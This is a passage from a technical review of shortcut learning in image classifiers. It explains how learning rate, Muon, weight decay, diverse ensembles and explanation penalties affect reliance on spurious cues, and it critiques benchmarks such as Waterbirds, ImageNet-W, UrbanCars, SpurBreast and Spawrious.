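| Wide ResNet101-2 | 10% | 24.9% | 33.5% |
| Fully connected | 25% | 35.2% | 35.4% |

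Accuracy generally rose with the rate until training became unstable, though the lowest and highest accuracies may not have come from the smallest and largest rates. The fully connected network's accuracy hardly changed, even with more conflict images. On coloured digits, where 2.5% of the training images were conflict images, accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% for ResNet18 and from 55.7% to 86.4% for ResNet50.

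The proposed explanation concerns mistakes that the network makes confidently. Early in training, the network follows the digit, so it gets the matching images right and the conflict images wrong. Large steps quickly increase the size of its scores, which makes it more confident in both cases. With two classes and a score difference of k in favour of the digit's class, the losses are

$$\ell_{\text{match}} = \log(1 + e^{-k}), \qquad \ell_{\text{conflict}} = \log(1 + e^{k})$$

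As k grows, the loss on a matching image shrinks towards zero, while the loss on a conflict image grows roughly in line with k. If 10% of the images are conflict images, they account for 32% of the total loss at k = 1, 87% at k = 3 and 99% at k = 5. When k is large, training behaves almost as if the dataset consisted only of conflict images. A small learning rate also produces large scores eventually, but the paper argues that by then the network may have memorised the conflict images and kept the shortcut for everything else.

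In support of this, the paper reports a strong correlation between accuracy and the peak share of the loss that came from conflict images during training. This is suggestive, but the learning rate could affect both without one causing the other. The supplement also tests a rival explanation, that high learning rates help by making the losses on matching and conflict images more equal. The opposite happened on Double MNIST, where the average loss on a matching image was about 1/100 of that on a conflict image at a low learning rate and less than 1/100,000 at a high one.

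The explanation may also account for a result that seems to contradict it. Shah and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3 on slabs with a noisy linear feature, and none of them made the networks use the slabs. But the examples that the linear feature got wrong had values close to zero, so a network following that feature wouldn't have been very confident about them at first, and they wouldn't have dominated the loss. The original MNIST-CIFAR has a correlation of 100%, so it has no conflict images that could dominate the loss.

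Some of the improvement may have little to do with the digit. ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 also rose with the learning rate, within a range of roughly 60% to 75%. The paper takes this as a sign that large steps also counter hidden shortcuts in ordinary photographs, and finds that networks trained with large steps give less weight to the background. But large steps may help a network learn photographs whether or not there is a digit above them. Reporting each network's accuracy as a fraction of what it achieves on photographs alone, at the same learning rate, would help separate the two effects.

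### Learning every feature at the same speed

Muon is a recent alternative to standard gradient descent that trains many networks faster. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) asked whether it also changes which features a network uses. Unlike the learning-rate study, theirs includes a setting where the spurious feature correlates perfectly with the label.

The singular value decomposition that Yunis applied to a network's weights also works for the gradient of a layer's weights, a matrix G:

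$$G = U S V^\top$$

The matrix S holds the strengths of the gradient's separate directions. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights further in the stronger directions, so if the strengths are 3 and 1, it moves them three times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon drops S and uses an approximation of UVᵀ, which moves the weights equally far in every direction.

Dragutinović and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a two-layer linear network that starts from tiny weights. Let s be the final strength of a feature in the network and σ(t) the strength it has reached at time t. Under idealised gradient descent,

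$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s - \sigma)$$

and under a simplified version of Muon,

$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s)$$

Suppose the digit has a final strength of 4, the planted feature has a final strength of 1, and both start at 0.01. With gradient descent, when the digit reaches half its final strength, the planted feature has reached only about 4% of its own. With simplified Muon, both features grow at the same speed, so the planted feature reaches its final strength when the digit is at a quarter of its own. If the strengths are swapped, gradient descent learns the planted feature first and little of the digit, while Muon learns more of the digit by the same stage.

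To test this in a convolutional network, they added one bright pixel to every MNIST training digit, in a different place for each class, so that the pixel's position always matched the label. They tested the networks on digits without a pixel and on conflict images, which had the pixel of another class. On conflict images, the network trained with gradient descent followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often.

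They also varied the pixel's brightness and compared each network's best accuracy on digits without a pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was dim, and Muon did better when it was bright. This agrees with the linear example if a brighter pixel is a stronger feature. It also explains why earlier researchers could reasonably recommend Muon for avoiding shortcuts, since their spurious features may have been stronger than the core ones.

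The brightness comparison uses the best moment in training. Finding that moment requires testing on digits without a pixel, so someone who had only the training images wouldn't know when to stop. When the pixel had standard brightness, the network trained with gradient descent relied on the digit early on and began to use the pixel more around the time its accuracy on digits without a pixel peaked. The conflict-image result doesn't depend on finding the best moment, because the two networks still differed at the end of training.

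### Weight decay and coloured borders

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Truong and Truong propose that this gradually moves a network away from shortcuts. Their argument is that a shortcut concentrates its effect in a few large weights, whereas a rule based on real features spreads its effect over many small ones. If both rules fit the training data, weight decay should favour the second. They estimate the time this takes as

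$$T \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda} \log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{real}}}$$

up to a constant factor, where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and each V is the sum of the squared weights. On their CIFAR-10 images with coloured borders, they report a ratio of up to 37 between the two sums. With ηλ = 0.0001, for example, the formula gives about 36,000 steps.

This predicts that weak weight decay leaves the shortcut in place, a moderate amount eventually removes it, and too much prevents learning altogether. They trained a six-layer convolutional network with a border that matched the class in 95% of the images, then tested it on photographs without borders:

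| Weight decay | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| Weak (0.001 to 0.01) | 58–69% |
| Moderate (0.05 to 0.3) | 55–58% |
| Strong (0.5 to 1.0) | 26–44% |

Under moderate weight decay, the total size of the weights rose and then fell, roughly as predicted. But accuracy on images without borders was no better than under weak decay, so there is little sign that the network switched from using the border to using the object. Truong and Truong acknowledge that the predicted relation between weight decay and delay didn't hold either.

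The premise is also uncertain. A border that matches the label perfectly might need only small weights, because it covers many pixels that all carry the same signal. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since it defines the shortcut as having the larger weights but later says networks find it first because its weights are smaller.

Correlation strength made a much larger difference than weight decay. With moderate decay, accuracy on images without borders was 78.2% at a correlation of 50%, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95% and 10.2% at 100%. The last figure is about chance for ten classes, although every training image had a border, so removing it also makes the test images unlike the training data.

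### Training many models to differ

The methods so far produce one network and hope that it uses the right part. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, who built the four-block collages in 2021, instead train a set of models that use different parts, and leave the choice among them until later. An ordinary ensemble doesn't achieve this, because its members all find the same simple feature. They therefore add a penalty that pushes the models apart:

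1. Start several models with different random weights, and train them together on the same collages.
2. For each collage, calculate how each model's score would respond to small changes in its input. This is the model's input gradient.
3. Compare the gradients of every pair of models. If two models respond to the same parts of the input in the same way, add a penalty to the loss.
4. Adjust all the models to reduce both their classification errors and the penalty.

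In simplified form, for models f₁ to f_N with classification losses L₁ to L_N, the training objective is

$$\sum_{i} L_i + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \nabla_x f_i \cdot \nabla_x f_j$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose again that an image consists of two numbers, s for the spurious part and c for the core part. Two models that both compute 5s have the gradient (5, 0), and the product of their gradients is 25. If one of them computes 5c instead, its gradient is (0, 5) and the product is zero. Both models still classify every training image correctly, so the penalty favours this solution over the one in which both use s.

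With real images, models can satisfy the penalty without learning anything about the photograph. One model could rely on the left half of the digit and another on the right half, so their gradients wouldn't overlap. Similarly, when Yunis blocked the strongest patterns in a network's weights, the next networks used finer details of the digits before they used the photographs. The method may therefore need more models than there are blocks in the image. Still, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues found that their penalty led some models to learn the more complex patterns.

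The collages also shrink the original pictures, so the photographs lose detail that helps identify an object. A model that relies entirely on the photograph can therefore score well below the usual CIFAR-10 accuracy. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on equally small photographs without competing blocks.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Lee, Yao and Finn, compares the models' answers instead of their gradients. Accurate models all give the same answers on perfectly correlated training images, so the method needs unlabelled images in which the correlation is weaker. It trains several output layers on a shared network to classify the training images correctly and to give answers on the unlabelled images that are as statistically independent of each other as possible.

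We can see why this can work from the four rules that fit the car-and-truck data perfectly: the digit rule, the vehicle rule, and two mixed rules, one that answers "truck" if either part points to a truck and one that does so only if both do. If all four combinations are equally common in the unlabelled images, the digit rule and the vehicle rule give answers that share no information. Every other pair shares at least 0.12 bits, and two copies of the digit rule share a full bit. The most independent pair is therefore the one that separates the two parts.

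The size of this advantage depends on how often the digit matches the vehicle in the unlabelled images. If they still matched in 95% of images, the digit and vehicle rules would share 0.71 bits and the two mixed rules 0.76. The penalty would still be lower for the pair that separates the two parts, but by a smaller margin. If they matched in every image, all the pairs would share a full bit and receive the same penalty.

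### Choosing among the models

One objection to training many models is that someone has to pick one. If the experimenters pick the model with the best score on the shifted test set and report that score, they have used the test answers to choose the model.

Luck accounts for little of the best model's score. If 64 models guessed at random between two classes, the best would score about 62% on average with 100 test images, but only about 51% with the 10,240 images in each collage test set. A model that scores much higher than 51% has learned something about the block being tested.

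The more serious problem is that the test set reveals which block counts as the core part, information that the training collages don't contain. Reporting the best model separately for each of the four test sets amounts to choosing a different core part each time. This shows that the set of trained models contains a suitable one, but not that anyone could find it without those test sets.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues accept that extra information is necessary, but argue that it can be used after training, just to choose a model. This may take very few labels. Suppose one model always classifies by the digit, while another classifies by the photograph and is right on 70% of conflict images. The digit model is wrong on all of them, so a single correct answer from the photograph model distinguishes the two. With four labelled conflict images, the chance that the photograph model gets none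 right is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

Finding the conflict images may take more work than labelling them. If the digit matches the photograph in 95% of the available images, it takes 80 images on average to find four conflicts. Comparing the models' predictions can narrow the search, since the useful images to label are those on which the predictions differ. If every available image has a matching digit, however, labelling won't help, and someone has to collect or construct images in which the two conflict. Choosing among many models with similar scores takes more labels than choosing between two that follow different parts.

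Retraining the last layer of a single network on the same few labels takes less compute than training a set of diverse models, but it works only if the network has already encoded the core part. Last-layer retraining recovered the least when the correlation was perfect and the core part was a photograph, so training diverse models is more attractive in that case.

The objection also applies to several single-network methods. The learned activation functions were chosen using images in which only one part predicted the label. Someone choosing between Muon and gradient descent would have to know whether the spurious feature is stronger than the core one. Using a large learning rate requires less information, because the conflict images are already in the training set and nobody needs to identify them. But finding the best rate still requires a test of whether the network is using the shortcut.

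### Telling the network where the cue is

If the experimenter knows which pixels contain the shortcut, there is a more direct option. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, whose Decoy-MNIST recipe puts a grey square in the corner of each digit, used it to test a penalty on the network's explanations. Someone marks the pixels that the network shouldn't use, and training then discourages the output from responding to small changes in them. In simplified form, if M is the set of marked pixels, the penalty is

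$$\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

A saliency map shows the same derivatives, so a network that satisfies the penalty will have a map with little or nothing in the marked area. That doesn't guarantee that the network has stopped using the area. Suppose that a network computes

$$f = 5\tanh(10s) + c$$

where tanh is a smooth step from −1 to 1. At s = 1 and s = −1, the curve is almost completely flat, so the derivative with respect to s is less than one millionth and the penalty is close to zero. Yet changing s from 1 to −1 changes the score by 10, and the network gets every conflict image wrong. The explanation looks right, but the behaviour hasn't changed.

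Methods of this kind therefore need to pass the same tests as any other, such as randomising the marked part. How well marking works also depends on the type of cue. A patch in a plain corner is easy to mark without covering anything useful. To mark a background, someone has to trace the object's outline in each image. Marking pixels can't separate a tint that covers the whole picture from the object, because the same pixels show both. Changing the tint at random during training would remove its link to the label without needing an explanation of what the network uses.

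## Do results from planted patches hold for shortcuts in real images?

Results from planted patches partly hold for real images. Networks trained on real images also rely on easy cues that happen to accompany a label, and their accuracy falls when those cues change. But they seldom ignore the object as completely as Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the photograph, especially if they learned to recognise that kind of object in earlier training.

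Training on real images differs from training on most planted datasets in four ways. First, a cue can overlap the object, as when a scanner affects the sharpness of every pixel, so blanking out either one damages the other. Second, the correlation is usually partial. For example, cows usually appear on grass but sometimes on beaches. Third, an image often contains several cues. Fourth, engineers often start from a network pretrained on a large image collection, whereas the Dominoes networks in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments started from random weights. Partial correlations and pretraining should make shortcuts weaker, while overlap and multiple cues make them harder to find and remove.

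### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A drain on an X-ray therefore suggests that someone has already made the diagnosis. Murali and colleagues trained a convolutional network to detect the condition in a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.94 when the diseased patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. (This AUC is the probability that a diseased patient's X-ray gets a higher score than a healthy patient's, so guessing gives 0.5.)

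The network probably used the drains, but this comparison is weaker evidence than a swap test because nobody added a drain to an X-ray or removed one. Patients with drains may have had larger collapses that were easier to see. The drain labels also came from another network, trained using radiology reports from a different collection. Boland and colleagues avoided both problems for the same disease by choosing which X-rays to mark with planted squares.

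Prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs to settle on an answer, was also a warning sign of the shortcut. After one pass through the data, many X-rays already had depths of about 4 or 40 in a 121-layer network. These peaks stayed nearly constant as training continued, while another at layer 88 grew. The mean depth was 53 when all the diseased patients had drains and 75 when none did. Murali and colleagues consider peaks at early layers suspicious because the diagnosis is difficult even for radiologists. Such peaks would be weaker evidence of a shortcut on an easier task, since ordinary MNIST digits also have low depths.

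Another experiment used photographs of cows and birds in which 90% of the training cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. On test images with the backgrounds reversed, a ResNet-18 got 59.9% right, while a network that used only the background would have got none right. When the training backgrounds were balanced, accuracy on the reversed images was 80.2%, so the correlation accounted for about 20 of the 40 percentage points of error.

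### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle with the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the class's validation photographs do. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues built on this observation to create ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a transparent watermark on every image. They found that the exact text didn't matter, so their watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut".

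The watermark lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, a loss of 26.7 points, compared with an average loss of 10.7 points across the networks tested. Part of the loss may occur simply because the watermark covers the object. The ResNet-50's average predicted probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 points, so wrong "carton" answers could account for the whole loss only if the network typically gave "carton" a probability of 28% or less when it chose that answer.

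Accuracy on cartons is better evidence of a shortcut. Adding a mark over the object raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 40 points, even though the mark should make the object harder to recognise.

| Network | Images used in training | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
| RegNet | ImageNet | −14.1 | +32 |
| RegNet (SEER) | A billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | −6.5 | +18 |
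| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14 (MAE) | ImageNet | −3.5 | +30 |
| ViT-L/14 (CLIP) | Image-caption pairs | −4.4 | +12 |
| ViT-H/14 (CLIP) | Two billion image-caption pairs | −3.6 | +16 |

MAE lost almost the same overall accuracy as the larger CLIP model but gained about twice as much on cartons. Across all the networks tested, those trained only on ImageNet gained 22 to 52 points on cartons, and those trained on larger collections gained 8 to 24. More varied data therefore seems to weaken the link between watermarks and cartons but doesn't remove it, perhaps because the large collections also contain watermarked cartons. Each class has only 50 validation images, so a gain of 12 points means six more images classified correctly.

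### Birds, tumours and pretraining

Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, contrasts most clearly with the Dominoes. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy on birds with scenery and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | With scenery | Plain grey |
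|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Plain grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the scenery was perfectly correlated with the type of bird, the network classified 38.4% of its worst group correctly, compared with 0% for the Dominoes networks. With the scenery removed, it recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained only on the birds, whereas Murali and colleagues' Dominoes networks classified clothes no better than chance once the digit was removed.

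Unfamiliar scenery can lower worst-group accuracy even when a network has not learned a new shortcut. The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so this training could not have taught it to link scenery with birds. It still did about as badly with scenery as the network trained at a correlation of 95%.

Pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many birds, is one possible reason for the difference between Waterbirds and the Dominoes. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the standard Waterbirds dataset with and without pretraining. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with pretraining and 12.8% from random weights. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised these to 90.6% and 50.8%.

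But pretraining supplied most of the network's ability to tell landbirds from waterbirds, so these figures don't show that it makes a network prefer birds to backgrounds. Even when Joshi and colleagues balanced the groups during training, which removes the advantage of the background, the network that started from random weights scored only 50.6%, about the same as guessing. The dataset has fewer than 5,000 training images, apparently too few to learn the difference from scratch.

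The comparison with the Dominoes changes the images, their size and the network as well as the starting weights. Fine-tuning one pretrained network on both datasets at 100% correlation would be a fairer test.

If pretraining helps by teaching the core feature in advance, it should help less when the core feature is unlike anything in ImageNet, such as a tumour in a breast MRI scan. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to tell whether a slice of such a scan contained a tumour. For each of several cues, they chose the training and validation images so that all tumour slices had one value of the cue and all healthy slices had another. In the field-strength dataset, for example, the tumour slices came from 1.5-tesla scanners and the healthy ones from 3-tesla scanners. The test images came from other patients and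 didn't have this correlation.

| Cue | Validation accuracy (ResNet-50 / transformer) | Test accuracy (ResNet-50 / transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% / 76% | 77% / 81% |
| Type of surgery | 70% / 75% | 74% / 77% |
| Ethnicity | 85% / 81% | 72% / 71% |
| Menopause status | 85% / 71% | 71% / 69% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% / 99% | 52% / 55% |
| Vertical flip | 100% / 100% | 52% / 52% |

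Pretraining did not visibly protect against the scanner or flip shortcuts. In ten repetitions with different patients, validation accuracy reached about 100% within a few passes through the data, but test accuracy stayed near 50%.

All five cues matched the label perfectly in training, but only two misled the networks badly. As in the planted experiments, how much a cue misled the networks depended on how easily they could extract it. A cue that is easy for a network to extract can be hard for a person to see. Won and colleagues say people can't tell 1.5-tesla images from 3-tesla ones by eye.

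The researchers call field strength a global cue and the flip a local one, though "local" is slightly misleading because a flip moves nearly every pixel. It rearranges the image without changing its tissue or texture. Neither cue is confined to a region that someone could blank out. The researchers planted the flip themselves, whereas field strength is a real difference between scanners.

### Two shortcuts at once

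Li and colleagues built a second dataset, UrbanCars, to test the effect of removing one of two shortcuts. Each image has a car in the centre, a street or country background, and another object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the car in 95% of training images, and so does the object. These matches are independent within each class, so both cues match in 90.25% of images, exactly one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

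Worst-group accuracy can't show which shortcut a network uses, as three simple rules illustrate:

| Rule | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow the object | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the car | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A repair that makes a network rely on another shortcut instead of the background leaves worst-group accuracy at 0%. Li and colleagues therefore report the accuracy drop for each shortcut separately. They found that many existing methods reduce reliance on one shortcut but increase reliance on another, which they compare to Whac-A-Mole.

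Gradient starvation may explain this. Qiu and colleagues' formula implies that a shortcut with a 95% correlation slows learning of the core feature to 0.19 times its normal speed. The shortcut would slow learning of a second shortcut by the same factor if the two are independent within each class. Making the background uninformative would then let the network learn the object on the right about five times as fast.

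*MiMu* (2025) found a related trade-off by adding shortcuts. Networks trained with a background shortcut did worst on changed images, while those trained with a watermark shortcut did better. Networks trained with both performed in between, so adding the watermark seems to have made them rely somewhat less on the background.

The ImageNet-W results are more mixed. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in various artistic styles can't rely as much on texture. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. But its accuracy over all classes fell by less, 17.3 points, perhaps partly because it was only 60.1% without the watermark.

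Li and colleagues' own remedy is to train an ensemble of last layers on images in which each known cue has been altered. This requires no labels for individual images, but someone has to list the cues first.

Another approach is to remove a cue from the network's internal values. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, test this on three large pretrained models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, with ImageNet-W as one of the tasks. If h is the list of values that a model computes for an image and v is a direction of length 1 that represents the cue, the edited values are

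$$\bar{h} = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

The edit removes the cue without affecting the object's signal if their directions are perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the edit also removes 36% of the object's signal along its own direction. This lowers accuracy on images without the cue, which Zaigrajew and colleagues call "collateral damage". A direction that detects a shortcut well isn't always safe to remove. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, separated images with and without a cue particularly well, but using its direction for the edit still caused some collateral damage.

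### More realistic images with adjustable cues

Joshi and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for having only two classes and one easy cue, and for needing a pretrained network. They argue that if a method improves Waterbirds accuracy, nobody can tell whether the network learned about birds from the method or from pretraining. Their software package, SpuCo, includes two new datasets.

SpuCoMNIST puts MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds and lets the designer vary how easy the colour is to learn. It has five classes of two digits each, and the colour matches the class in 99.5% of the training images. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 0% with a large coloured area, 66% with a medium one and 97% with a small one. The correlation was equally strong in all three, so correlation strength is a poor guide to how much harm a cue will do unless one also knows how easy the cue is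 to learn.

The dataset can also include wrong labels, which the planted datasets usually leave out. When 0.1% of the labels were wrong, worst-group accuracy under group-balanced training fell from 76.8% to 64.2%. So few errors can have a large effect because true conflict images make up only 0.5% of the data. A mislabelled image usually has a colour that disagrees with its label too, so about one in six of the apparent conflict images would be mislabelled, and balancing gives these images extra weight.

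SpuCoAnimals uses ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Each class has 10,000 training images with a typical background and 500 with an unusual one. Birds typically appear on their usual backgrounds, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights recognised 89.9% of small dogs indoors but only 8.3% outdoors. Balancing the groups and augmenting the images raised worst-group accuracy to 49.1%. Refitting the last layer instead raised it to 42.6%, far below the 90.6% that refitting achieved on Waterbirds with pretraining. CLIP sorted the backgrounds, so some photographs may be in the wrong group.

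Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) consider Waterbirds and a similar benchmark of celebrity hair colour too easy, since existing methods already exceed 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and a network can get half of the answers right by guessing. For their own benchmark, *Spawrious*, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as jungle, snow and desert. A captioning model then helped them discard pictures without a visible dog.

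In the simpler tests, each breed appears on its own usual background in 97% of the images in one part of the training data and 87% in another. In the harder design, two breeds share two backgrounds, and the other two breeds share two others. The test images swap the backgrounds between the pairs.

This design resembles Du's experiment, in which the network almost always chose one of the two labels that the digit allowed. A network that treated the backgrounds in the same way would get every swapped image wrong. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 got between 53% and 84% right on the three versions, compared with 98% to 99% on images like those in training. Swapping the backgrounds lowered accuracy considerably, but the background didn't rule out the right answer as the digit had. Pretraining may explain some of the difference, since ImageNet includes many dog breeds, and a forest is also a more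 varied cue than a digit.

Lynch and colleagues chose the easy, medium and hard versions of Spawrious by how well an ordinary network did on them, and they have no theory of what makes a combination hard. They also acknowledge that their shortcuts are all backgrounds. Joshi and colleagues object that both Spawrious and the datasets of Li and colleagues are synthetic and contain only one easy cue. However, of the datasets from Li and colleagues, UrbanCars contains two cues, and ImageNet-W uses a watermark that imitates one found in real photographs.

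### Small objects and unusual places

In the Dominoes, the core part always fills half of the image and stays in the same place, whereas objects in photographs vary in size and position. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes. They then pasted each object at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto either its own background or one from another photograph. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, a pretrained convolutional network that gets 85.9% on ordinary ImageNet images.

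| Object's share of the image | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

For centred objects, changing the background lowered performance by 12 points when the object was large and 39 when it was small. Moving the object to the corner had a much smaller effect. A benchmark with a fixed object size would therefore miss how strongly the background's effect depends on size. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that larger birds made networks more robust on Waterbirds.

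Some of the loss may come from the images. Fatima and colleagues pasted objects as rectangles instead of cutting them out along their outlines, and some backgrounds still contained objects that the annotators hadn't marked. If an image is labeled as a small insect but shows many other objects, a network that names one of those objects is marked wrong, but it hasn't necessarily used a shortcut.

Standard augmentation wasn't a reliable remedy. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on objects against their own backgrounds, but lowered its accuracy on objects of every size placed in the corner of a random background. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of images from every combination worked better. For the smallest centred objects, it shrank the accuracy gap between familiar and random backgrounds from 34 points to 8.

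### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images have no fixed set of training labels, so a benchmark designer can't correlate a patch with a label. Researchers instead look for cues that already mislead these models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started with questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept those where people and models traced the error to a spurious correlation. It then checked them with generated images. The benchmark covers 124 kinds of correlation, with one realistic and ten synthetic questions for each. The best of 15 models got 37.1% right.

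The benchmark contains only cases chosen because they fooled one of these models, so that figure doesn't measure how often they fail in ordinary use. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, and accuracy also rose on kinds of correlation left out of the fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the model learned to consider the whole image. It may also have learned that the most typical answer in this benchmark is usually wrong. A test that mixed in ordinary questions could rule this out.

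*PragMatch* (2026) comes closer to a planted patch. It tests whether models can tell if an image and its caption are sarcastic together, and it adds a cue associated with sarcasm to pairs that are merely unrelated, for which the right answer is still "not sarcastic". Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, got 99.3% of these pairs right without the cue and between 76.1% and 88.3% with it, depending on the type of cue. But it recognised only 19.3% of the truly sarcastic pairs, so its high score without the cue came largely from its tendency to answer "not sarcastic". Two other models gave that answer for nearly every pair, sarcastic or not, so their stable scores are not evidence that they can resist a shortcut.
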